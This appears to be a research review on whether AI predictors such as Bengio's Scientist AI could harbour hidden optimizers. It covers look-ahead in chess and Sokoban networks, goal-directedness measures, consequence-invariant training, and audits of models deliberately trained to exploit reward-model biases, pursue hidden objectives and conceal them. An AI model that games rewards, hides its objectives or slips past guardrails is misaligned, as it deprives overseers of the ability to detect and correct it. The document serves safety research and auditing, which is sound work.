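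*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, which leads to a different objection. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

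For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has fixed its weights. The Sokoban network can plan around a new wall because the wall appears in its input. But its kernels encode the effect of a push, so if a push suddenly moved a box two squares, the network would presumably keep planning as if it moved the box one square.

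The network selects moves for their effects on the boxes, whether or not we call it an agent. Its makers wanted it to put boxes on targets and rewarded it for that, so it is not a hidden optimizer. The case shows that reinforcement learning can produce a planner whose internal criterion doesn't quite match the reward.

### Optimizing a loss in order to predict

The Sokoban network compares routes internally and also moves boxes in its environment. *Selection vs Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats these as two kinds of optimization, selection and control. Control means steering something directly, as a thermostat does. Selection means searching through candidates, which a network can do without controlling anything.

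In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) found evidence of selection in transformers trained only to predict sequences. In the simplest case, each item s in a sequence is a list of numbers that follows the rule

s_{t+1} = W s_t + noise

Every sequence has its own randomly chosen matrix W, so the network can't memorize it and has to infer it from the items so far. One way to do this is to look for the matrix Φ that minimizes the squared error on those items:

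L(Φ) = ½ Σ_i ‖s_{i+1} − Φ s_i‖²

Gradient descent approaches this matrix in small steps. One step of size η, starting from zero, gives the prediction

Φ s_t = η Σ_i s_{i+1} (s_i · s_t)

An attention layer without the usual softmax can compute exactly this. It compares the current item with each earlier one, then adds up the items that followed those earlier ones, weighting each by how well the item before it matched.

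For the invented sequence of single numbers 1, 2, 4, one step with η = 0.1 gives Φ = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for the next number is 4. A second step raises Φ to 1.5 and the prediction to 6. Further steps bring Φ closer to its correct value of 2 and the prediction closer to 8.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single simplified layer on such sequences, its weights came to match this one-step method almost exactly. In a network with six such layers, they replaced the 3,200 weights of each attention head with a formula of only 16 numbers and lost almost no accuracy. The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. As a seven-layer network saw more of a sequence, its errors fell in almost the same way as the errors of a related algorithm run for seven steps. Probes could also read the next item more accurately from later layers.

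*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) supports part of this with a proof that training leads a simplified one-layer transformer to perform one step of gradient descent on a regression problem if the first items of the sequences satisfy a certain condition. But the network recovers the true distribution only under a stricter condition.

Developers can also build such a procedure into a predictor. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes language models with up to 1 billion weights whose layers solve a similar regression problem at every token. The solver takes more steps on some sequences than on others. At each size tested, these models predicted text better than several alternatives with the same basic design.

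Von Oswald and colleagues present their 2023 result as a toy model of mesa-optimization. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that solving a regression problem isn't agentic behaviour. They seem right, because the procedure scores each candidate Φ only by how well it fits numbers the network has already received, so nothing that happens after the network answers can affect the score. If the sequence were a share price, and a high forecast would make people buy, the regression would still give the same forecast as if nobody were going to read it.

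Whether one gradient step counts as search is also debatable, since the layer computes a weighted sum without comparing the errors of two candidates. But even an exhaustive search over Φ would not select an answer because of its effects.

The maze network described earlier, which learned from solved mazes without rewards, is a similar case. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. The post adds that the network's range of goals is too limited to tell us much about more capable mesa-optimizers.

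### What Leela adds

Leela's look-ahead is harder to classify than regression because it concerns the consequences of moves that Leela itself might play. In the knight puzzle, the network rates the sacrifice highly because it leads to checkmate. If a program plays the network's top move, the network is choosing a move for its effect on the game. But if someone uses the same move probabilities to forecast what Leela's search program would pick, the network is modelling another system's planning. The computation is the same in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from the activations alone how the output is being used.

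Leela therefore shows that training a network to predict can produce look-ahead when a planner supplies the training targets. Nobody has found evidence that Leela has a goal beyond the game. Such a goal might show up as errors that serve it, for example if Leela consistently underrated quick wins because this made games last longer.

The preference for safe moves that Sandmann and colleagues found is a systematic error, but it looks more like a useful heuristic than a goal. To show that an error serves a goal, researchers would have to change which outputs lead to the supposed goal and see whether the error changes to match.

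Leela is also a weak test of whether predictors develop wider goals, because its input is a chess position. It learns nothing about who will use its answer or what will happen outside the game, whereas a scientific predictor trained on text would learn a great deal about both.

### Predicting a chemist's plan

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. Suppose someone asks a predictor which of two routes a chemist will use to make a compound. Route A has five steps with a yield of 90% each, and route B has three steps with a yield of 80% each. The overall yield is therefore about 59% for A and 51% for B, but B is quicker. Because this chemist usually cares more about yield than speed, the predictor gives A a probability of 70%.

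To reach this answer, the predictor represented two sequences of future actions, evaluated their consequences and used the result. Probes might find both routes in its activations, and if researchers changed the yield it had computed for A, its answer would change. The predictor would come close to meeting all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning, except that the actions are the chemist's. A probe that detects "route A" in the activations doesn't show whether the plan is the predictor's own or the chemist's.

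A test that checks only for planning would therefore reject an honest predictor, and a predictor that passed it would probably be worse at forecasting what chemists do. Similarly, to predict whether a rival laboratory will publish first, a predictor has to consider which experiments the laboratory still needs, when its funding ends, and whether it is keeping a result secret. Bengio and colleagues expect an honest predictor to model other people's planning and deception, and even to forecast the effects of its own answers.

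An honest answer may therefore depend on who will read it. A forecast favouring A may persuade the chemist to choose A, and an accurate predictor has to allow for this. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a question whose answer can no longer affect the event. Suppose the chemist has already chosen a route, but the predictor's input doesn't show which one. The predictor's answer will decide only which of two suppliers receives an unrelated order, and a coin toss determines which answer sends the order to which supplier.

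An honest predictor should give 70% however the coin lands. If its answer regularly shifts in favour of one supplier, the answer's effects are influencing the prediction. This applies Kenton and colleagues' idea that a system may be aiming at the effects of its outputs if it adapts when those effects change. They point out that people can learn about such changes just by being told. A predictor that reads text could also learn about them from the question, even though its weights no longer change.

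A test for planning can also miss biased answers. If training rewards a predictor when users approve of its answers, it might learn to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. It could do this without computing the consequences of its answers, so researchers looking for plans would find none.

### Measuring goals from behaviour

Several groups have tried to measure directly how strongly a system pursues goals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this by checking how well the assumption that a system has a goal predicts its behaviour. They start with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese has a utility U of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. A mouse that wants the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes should choose move d with probability

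π_β(d) = exp(β U(d)) / Σ_{d′} exp(β U(d′))

At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more reliably. The researchers choose the β that best fits the real mouse and compare the fit with random guessing between n moves:

goal-directedness = max_β E[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because assuming that it cares about cheese predicts its moves perfectly. If researchers don't know the goal, they can try many possible utility functions and take the highest score.

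The score gives evidence about what a system pursues, but not about how it does so. A chess network that uses heuristics and one that looks ahead get the same score if they play the same moves. A more serious problem for predictors is that accurate predictions can have good effects. Accurate storm warnings save lives, so a weather predictor could score as if it were pursuing the goal of saving lives even if it only forecasts the weather.

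MacDermott and colleagues also explain why their method would reveal little about the text a language model writes. With enough utility functions to choose from, one will reward exactly the text the model produces, so any model that always gives the same output for the same input gets the highest possible score. Researchers therefore have to measure effects outside the text. If they choose the wrong effects, they may get a low score for a system that strongly pursues something else. The method also requires them to run different policies in the same environment, and a score from one set of situations may not hold in another.

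*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses a related method. It generates policies in two ways, one more goal-directed than the other, and calculates how much more likely the observed policy is under the more goal-directed way. The score again shows only whether a policy looks like the product of a goal, because policies that behave identically get the same score whatever happens inside them.

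### Looking for goals inside the network

A system may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill or has misunderstood the situation. Everitt and colleagues (2025) address this with a measure that takes into account what a language model can do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also looked inside the model. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, maps of small mazes and asked it to walk to a marked square.

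When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, though nobody had asked it to, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. It could have learned that association without having a goal of collecting keys, and we can't determine from its behaviour alone whether it has such a goal.

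They then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations before it began reasoning. The probes identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9% would have been right in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

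This is only moderate evidence. Averaged across maze sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were right for the real maze but only 82.5% for the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction explains the model's behaviour less well overall. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the player and the goal, but this also gives each move more chances to count as right.

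The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves with another probe. The probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Patching changed the model's choices only when the researchers patched every layer at once and at particular tokens. They therefore don't claim to have shown that the model uses the maps and plans they decoded.

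The researchers also knew the model's goal in advance because they had put it in the prompt. To find a hidden optimizer's goal, they would have to look for something nobody had described, and the model might also contain many accurate representations of other people's goals.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from behaviour or internal mechanisms. This is a serious objection to any single score for how goal-directed a system is, but it matters less for narrower questions, such as whether a predictor changes its forecast when a different supplier stands to gain. Researchers can test that without agreeing on what a goal is, though they have to guess which effects to test.

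## Does the Scientist AI design rule out a hidden optimizer by the way it is trained?

Goals are hard to measure in a finished network, so developers could instead train a predictor in a way that doesn't push it to acquire any. Yoshua Bengio and coauthors proposed this approach, called Scientist AI, in 2025. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal that June, is trying to build it. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

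Bengio and colleagues trace unintended goals to two parts of current training. Language models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of. Scientist AI drops both. Its central part, the Predictor, receives a statement y and context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

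### Keeping claims apart from facts

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that if the internet filled up with pages saying the Earth is flat, a language model trained on them would start to say the same. The Scientist AI's training data would instead record only that a certain author wrote this in a certain place on a certain date. More such pages would teach the Predictor about the people who write them, without necessarily making a flat Earth seem more likely.

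Bengio and colleagues call this labelling contextualization. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results are labelled as facts. Everything else, including most scientific papers, is labelled as a communication act, a record that somebody said something.

If nearly all the data consists of communication acts, the Predictor needs another way to learn about facts. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain each record. When a record shows that an author claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. The Predictor then estimates how likely x is, and training adjusts that estimate according to how well it helps explain the data. A user who later asks about x in the same factual form should get this estimate rather than an imitation of what a person would say.

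This only works if "x is true" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the Predictor. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) conceded that the meaning could drift and suggested tests to catch this. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They want the Predictor to start from random weights instead of an existing language model, so that it learns only from labelled data.

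### The Bayesian posterior

Training pushes the Predictor's answers towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after taking all the data into account:

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

D_n is the training data, with n records. The prior, P₀, assigns probabilities before any data arrive. It covers a vast range of causal models, which are programs that describe how the world works, and favours shorter ones.

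Suppose two theories could explain how a drug works. The prior gives theory A 80% and theory B 20%. The observed data had a 10% chance of occurring under A and a 60% chance under B. Multiplying gives 0.08 for A and 0.12 for B, so the posterior is 40% for A and 60% for B. If the drug cures a patient with probability 10% under A and 90% under B, the posterior probability of a cure is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 58%. The calculation does not depend on whether anyone would gain from a higher or lower answer.

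Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates this posterior. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be incomplete or the prior poor. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss J(Q) that is zero when the predictor Q matches the posterior and positive otherwise. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many statements, so training has to work by removing inconsistencies, such as those between the Predictor's estimates for related statements.

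### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate target isn't enough if developers choose between predictors in the wrong way. Suppose they release two checkpoints (copies of a predictor saved during training) to forecast bank failures, and keep the one with the lower error. If the forecast is 30%, each bank has a 30% chance of failing. But a forecast of 90% starts runs on the banks, and 90% of them fail.

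The copy that says 30% has an average loss of 0.61, and the one that says 90% has an average loss of 0.33. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the developers would keep the copy that causes bank failures, because outcomes with probabilities near 0 or 1 are easier to predict. Even though the developers never wrote a reward for bank failures, choosing checkpoints by error measured after deployment favoured a predictor for its effects.

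Consequence-invariant training forbids the loss and the rules for updating weights and choosing checkpoints from favouring any predictor because of what its answers cause, whether developers observe those effects, predict them or merely want them. Developers may choose checkpoints by their error on the fixed data. They may also add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

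Bengio and colleagues give a formal version based on symmetry. Let σ be a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss after deployment. σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the rearranged question:

(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

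J(σQ) = J(Q)

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

Here ν is the probability that training step t turns the previous predictor into the next one. Rearranging equally likely futures must not change a predictor's score or the probability that training moves from one predictor to another.

In the earlier example with two suppliers, a coin toss decided which answer sent an order to which supplier. Suppose Q shifts its answer to favour the first supplier. Swapping heads and tails gives σQ, which favours the second supplier just as strongly. If training rewarded orders for the first supplier, it would score Q better than σQ, which would break the condition.

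Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition's limits with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Published forecasts can influence which way it moves. A predictor that treats mirrored futures alike can't always steer the number towards 5, because it would also have to steer it towards −5. But it could steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

Harmful goals in the real world may not have an equally likely mirror image. For example, it is unclear which rearrangement would swap a future where a system gains computing power with one where it doesn't, while leaving everything else equally likely. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, but they don't analyse this. They also leave open exactly how the formal condition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

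### Forecasting the effects of an answer

The Predictor still has to forecast what its own answers will cause. To do this, it treats publication as an outside intervention, and answers questions such as how likely a bank is to fail *if* the system publishes q. A published forecast is consistent when

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

In the bank example, both 30% and 90% meet this condition. The Scaffold, an ordinary program around the Predictor with explicit rules that people can audit, chooses between them. It might choose the forecast that is less likely to cause harm. This puts the preference about outcomes in readable code, but the Predictor has to evaluate both forecasts correctly first. Fornasiere and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

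The Scaffold also runs a guardrail before releasing an answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log odds of some harmful event H, compared with withholding the answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the Scaffold returns no prediction. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

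The guardrail relies on the same Predictor it checks. A hidden optimizer inside the Predictor could produce a harmful answer and also underestimate its harm, so that the guardrail lets it through.

### The reply to the inner-optimizer objection

Hubinger and colleagues' work on mesa-optimizers suggests the objection that training might produce an optimizer even if nothing in the loss rewards one. Fornasiere and colleagues begin their reply by arguing that a network with random weights, where training starts, has no coherent goals, and that the exact posterior, where training would ideally end, does not favor answers for their effects. Any real predictor will fall between these two points, where a hidden optimizer could still arise.

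Bengio and colleagues argue that an imperfectly trained predictor would cause serious harm only if its errors followed a very particular pattern. It would have to underestimate danger on many related questions, but answer other questions well enough that people kept using it. Few randomly initialized predictors would have this pattern. Training does not directly push predictors towards it, and the errors raise the loss.

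Bengio used the board game Go to illustrate how unlikely a random predictor is to reliably steer people towards a difficult goal. If only 1 in 100 moves is good enough at each turn, a player choosing at random has a chance of about 10⁻²⁰⁰ of making 100 good enough moves in a row. Predictors that reliably steer people towards such a goal should be similarly rare among random predictors.

The formal argument sorts predictors into bands of roughly equal loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. At every training step,

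Pr(dangerous) ≤ C · R

For example, if one predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training can raise this share up to a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. If training can raise the share a trillionfold, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

To argue that R is small, Bengio and colleagues use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Each question is a dimension, and a predictor's errors form an arrow in this space. Suppose there are d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. If the arrow points in a random direction, the share of its squared length that lies in those m dimensions averages m/d. The probability that the share reaches some higher value v is at most

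exp[−(d/2) · D(v ‖ m/d)]

where D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

If a thousand out of a million questions are relevant to the harm, the average share is 0.1%. If causing the harm requires a share of 1%, the probability is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. A real predictor could answer far more than a million questions, which would make the probability even lower.

A neural network's answers all depend on the same weights, so one change to the weights can shift thousands of answers together. Its errors therefore don't point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the loss and contain many predictors.

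### Proofs, assumptions and partly trained predictors

The bound takes only a few lines to prove. Most of the uncertainty is in the steps that would make C and R small.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior treats rearranged futures alike | Proved from the definitions |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C · R | Proved, assuming that C is finite |
| A sharper bound holds within each loss band | Proved, given assumptions about the band's geometry and how training selects within it |
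| R is small | Argued informally |
| C is small | Argued informally |
| Training approaches the posterior | Assumed |
| The exact posterior, used with the guardrail, is safe enough | Assumed, or to be checked for each use |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with tests proposed |

For a predictor trained without limit, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler argument that doesn't need C or R. If the predictor's answers approach the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the predictor becomes safe too. But we can't tell from this argument how much training is enough. The C · R bound is meant to address this, because it applies after every training step, but nobody can calculate C or R directly.

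The assumption that training approaches the posterior only requires large errors to become rare among the questions users actually ask. A predictor that answered accurately except in a few unusual situations could meet this standard for a long time. In principle, the training loss covers those situations, and Bengio and colleagues require training to include a minimum share of safety questions. But any real training run can check only a small sample of the possible questions.

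The definition of "dangerous" also narrows the result. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers. A predictor could contain a hidden optimizer and still fall below this limit, so the argument bounds the probability of certain harms without ruling out a hidden optimizer.

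The rarity argument also concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It gives much less protection against a hidden optimizer with the goal of making one bank fail, which might need only one wrong forecast and one underestimate of harm.

### Does look-ahead in Leela count against the argument?

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from an earlier model's searches. This training used no signal from the consequences of the network's outputs, unless its developers selected versions by playing strength, but the network still learned to look ahead.

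Leela's look-ahead doesn't contradict the central claim of Bengio and colleagues, who expect an honest predictor to model planning. Look-ahead helped Leela match answers that were already fixed. Choosing an answer for its effects on the world wouldn't have helped, since no output could change those answers. In this respect, Leela shows only that being able to plan is different from having a goal that the plans serve.

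Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but say that a classifier trained with log likelihood is not goal-directed. Leela's policy network is trained as this kind of classifier, but it gives high probabilities to winning moves, so it fits both descriptions.

Leela also makes the argument from rarity less convincing. Networks that look ahead are surely very rare among networks with random weights, but they may be common among those that predict search results as well as Leela does, because look-ahead is one way to reach that accuracy. The same could be true of hidden optimizers if something about them helped prediction. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem, which is why they claim that dangerous predictors are rare at *every* level of loss. But for the lowest levels, which matter most in practice, the main support for this claim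 is the geometric argument.

A mechanism can develop without a direct training signal, as look-ahead did in Leela. One argument in the discussion of the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* is that the best predictor is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of heuristics. The opposing argument is that developers fit predictors to past observations rather than asking an existing agent to predict.

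The opposing argument deals well with direct incentives, since a predictor can improve its score on past data only by predicting them better. It is less persuasive about by-products of training, such as a general planning mechanism that a network might learn in order to predict people and then, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, reuse for goals of its own. Contextualization should make this less likely by letting the network represent other people's goals as facts about those people, but whether it does is an empirical question.

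Leela's errors also show why mistakes shouldn't be modeled as independent. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, where the guardrail would have to miss the danger in 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 messages in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all 10,000. They stress that this is an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

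In Leela, by contrast, a single preference for safe moves contributed to thousands of the errors that Sandmann and colleagues collected. Nothing suggests that this preference serves a hidden goal, but training can produce a large, systematic pattern of errors without directly encouraging it.

### A hidden actor in the explanation

Another objection is that a predictor might take on the goals of a strategic actor it has learned about. The posterior might favor an explanation of the data that involves a hidden actor of this kind, such as someone who has secretly arranged the evidence.

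Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can describe a malicious agent without being one. If an explanation involving such an agent became dominant, people could find it by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. That explanation should also make the system more cautious, because the agent's plans would raise the estimated probability of harm and lead the guardrail to withhold more answers.

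The reply is convincing when the explanation includes the harm the actor intends, but less convincing when the explanation wrongly implies that a dangerous action is safe. The posterior would then underestimate the harm, and a predictor that matched it perfectly wouldn't count as dangerous, because the definition uses the posterior's own probabilities. Bengio and colleagues set aside whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards and whether somebody has manipulated the data or the prior.

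Bengio and colleagues also consider a hidden process in the Predictor's weights that produces plausible explanations while steering the Predictor's answers about safety. The Explainer makes this harder because its reasons must be written in ordinary language, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each one. Reasons that don't support the conclusion should create inconsistencies that raise the loss. But some of what a network represents may never appear in words. They acknowledge that they have only partly solved this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge. For what remains, they rely on the same argument that coordinated errors are rare.

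### From predictor to agent

The Predictor can become part of an agent without developing any goals of its own. In April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin, the host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that a program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and then choose what to do based on those estimates. LawZero plans to build such an agent after the guardrail. Bengio expects a modified form of training to give the agent the same kind of safety guarantee, but the 2026 argument doesn't cover agents.

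An agent built this way has its goal in code that people can read, so it wouldn't be a hidden optimizer. But a program that keeps picking the highest-scoring action will also tend to find the Predictor's mistakes. If the Predictor badly overrates one plan in a thousand, a program that compares a thousand plans will often choose that one. The definition of harm would also have to hold up under the same search. Bengio and colleagues say that writing such a definition would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their argument about the Predictor alone doesn't depend on a perfect definition.

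They also warn that training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure that the design tries to remove. Developers who want a more capable agent would have a strong reason to break the rule against this kind of training, which the safety argument depends on.

### Tests so far

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its formal argument as dependent on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee". Bengio and colleagues leave empirical tests of those assumptions to future work.

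In November 2026, LawZero's research page described one experiment, on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers masked some of a model's activations or added random noise to them during one sentence, then asked the model which sentence was affected. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to anyone who studies networks by changing their activations, but it doesn't test the Predictor or consequence-invariant training.

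Bengio and colleagues suggest a more direct test. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting weights, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. They could also check whether information available during training, such as the size of the weight updates, can be used to identify the dangerous predictors. If it can, training might favour those predictors by accident, and C could be large. Finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss would refute the claim that they are rare there, while finding none would be weaker evidence because a search can miss them.

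## Could these methods certify that a scientific predictor contains no hidden optimizer?

One good experiment can establish that a network looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues disabled a single attention connection in Leela, and the network then gave the correct move a much lower probability. Finding no look-ahead in a thousand other positions wouldn't have undone that evidence. To certify that a predictor contains no hidden optimizer, researchers would have to account for every mechanism the network might use and every input it might receive. If they look for one kind of mechanism on a sample of inputs and find nothing, they have ruled out only that mechanism, and only on similar inputs.

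Some of the negative results described earlier turned out to be wrong. Patching attention heads one at a time missed the heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, and probes missed the competing routes in the Sokoban network. In both cases the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for.

### What the chess and Sokoban researchers could rely on

The chess studies depended on known best lines of play, and there is no equivalent for predicting whether a new drug will work. If a predictor biased its answer to influence which drug a company develops, researchers would have to guess that effect before they knew what to look for.

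In both games, researchers could also map the network's activations onto the board. A scientific predictor reads statements in words, and researchers have nothing comparable to map its activations onto. Transcoders can supply labels for the activations, but these are neither complete nor fully reliable.

Researchers used the rules of Sokoban to choose which concepts to look for, such as the direction of each push. By definition, nobody specified a hidden optimizer's objective, so there are no rules to guess it from.

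These networks are also small. The largest open language models in the planning studies have about 55,000 times as many weights as the Sokoban network, and even in the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues left some channels unlabeled. An explanation of how the network plans can omit those channels, but a certificate has to cover them because they could contain an unexpected mechanism.

### How much a clean test result proves

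Suppose researchers have a detector that raises an alarm whenever a hidden optimizer influences an answer. They run the predictor on n randomly chosen questions and hear no alarm. If the optimizer influences a share p of all such questions, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

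With 30,000 questions, the limit is 1 in 10,000, so if a predictor answers a million questions a day, about 100 of those answers could still be influenced.

Real detectors miss things. If the detector catches only a share s of the cases, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(s·n)

A detector that finds 60% of planted cases therefore gives a limit of 1 in 6,000. Researchers would need 5 million clean results to lower the limit to 1 in a million. They also have to assume that the detector finds natural cases as often as planted ones. If it finds only 5% of natural cases, the 1 in 6,000 limit rises to 1 in 500, and if it finds none, the test gives no limit.

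The bound concerns how often an optimizer acts, which may have little to do with how much harm it does. One false forecast could start a run on a bank. If the optimizer acts on only one question in 10 million, a test with 30,000 questions has a 0.3% chance of including such a question. Other parts of the network could also suppress the optimizer's influence on most inputs, much as Leela's late layers override some solutions that look-ahead supports.

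The limit also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. Suppose questions about failing banks make up 1 in 100,000 of the pool the test is drawn from, but 1 in 100 once a financial regulator starts using the predictor. The test has a 74% chance of including no such question. If it included none, the optimizer could influence every answer about failing banks, or 1% of all answers, which is a hundred times the limit.

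Researchers can reduce this problem for the dangers they think of by testing more questions about those topics, such as banks or weapons. They could also search for inputs that make the detector respond strongly, instead of drawing inputs at random. A search is better at finding a rare trigger, but if it finds nothing, the formula above doesn't apply, because the inputs weren't a random sample.

False alarms are another difficulty. A detector that responds to planning will also respond when an honest predictor works out what a chemist will do. A 1% false alarm rate on a 30,000-question test produces about 300 false alarms, and somebody has to show that each one is false. Researchers can make the detector less sensitive, but then s falls and the limit gets worse.

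### Searching for an objective that somebody planted

To measure how much a detector misses, researchers need networks known to contain something hidden. The forum post *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks* proposes training two sets of models that seem to do the same task. Only one set also performs a hidden computation that leads to some later outcome. A good detector should flag the models in that set before the outcome occurs and pass the others.

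One commenter suggests a simple version in which researchers would train a model to solve hard packing puzzles, train a linear probe to read the solutions from its activations, and then train the model to refuse such puzzles. If the probe still found the solutions, the model would still be doing most of the computation, since a linear probe can't solve the puzzles alone. Another commenter points out that a failed probe wouldn't prove that the model had stopped solving them.

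*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a larger experiment of this kind, which Anthropic ran in 2025. Reward models are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of a human judge. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these biases were real and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited others that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the model had learned they score well, so this is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective of scoring well. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this objective.

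Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to some of the training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had no access, did not. On the fastest team, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the crucial documents in 90 minutes. This tool is similar to a transcoder, but it rewrites a set of activations as a list of mostly inactive features instead of imitating part of the network.

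The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. Anthropic later found that an ordinary text search of the training data, using the same sentence, worked as well as this apparent way of extracting a secret from the model.

Another result is more encouraging for interpretability. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a text search for the recipe found only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model biases. Switching these on and off showed that they were partly responsible for the chocolate, a cause that neither the behaviour itself nor the text search had revealed.

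A test with four teams and one model is too small to give a reliable success rate. Anthropic also warns that a real model's faults may not come from a small set of documents that explains them all. This would be especially true of an optimizer that arose as a by-product of learning to predict, because no document would mention its objective.

### Success rates in AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such tests repeatable. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two more to train the model not to confess it.

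The researchers used an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 as their investigator. It questioned a model, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. They ran it 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one basic prompting tool | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
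| Chat and a tool in which a second AI writes many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

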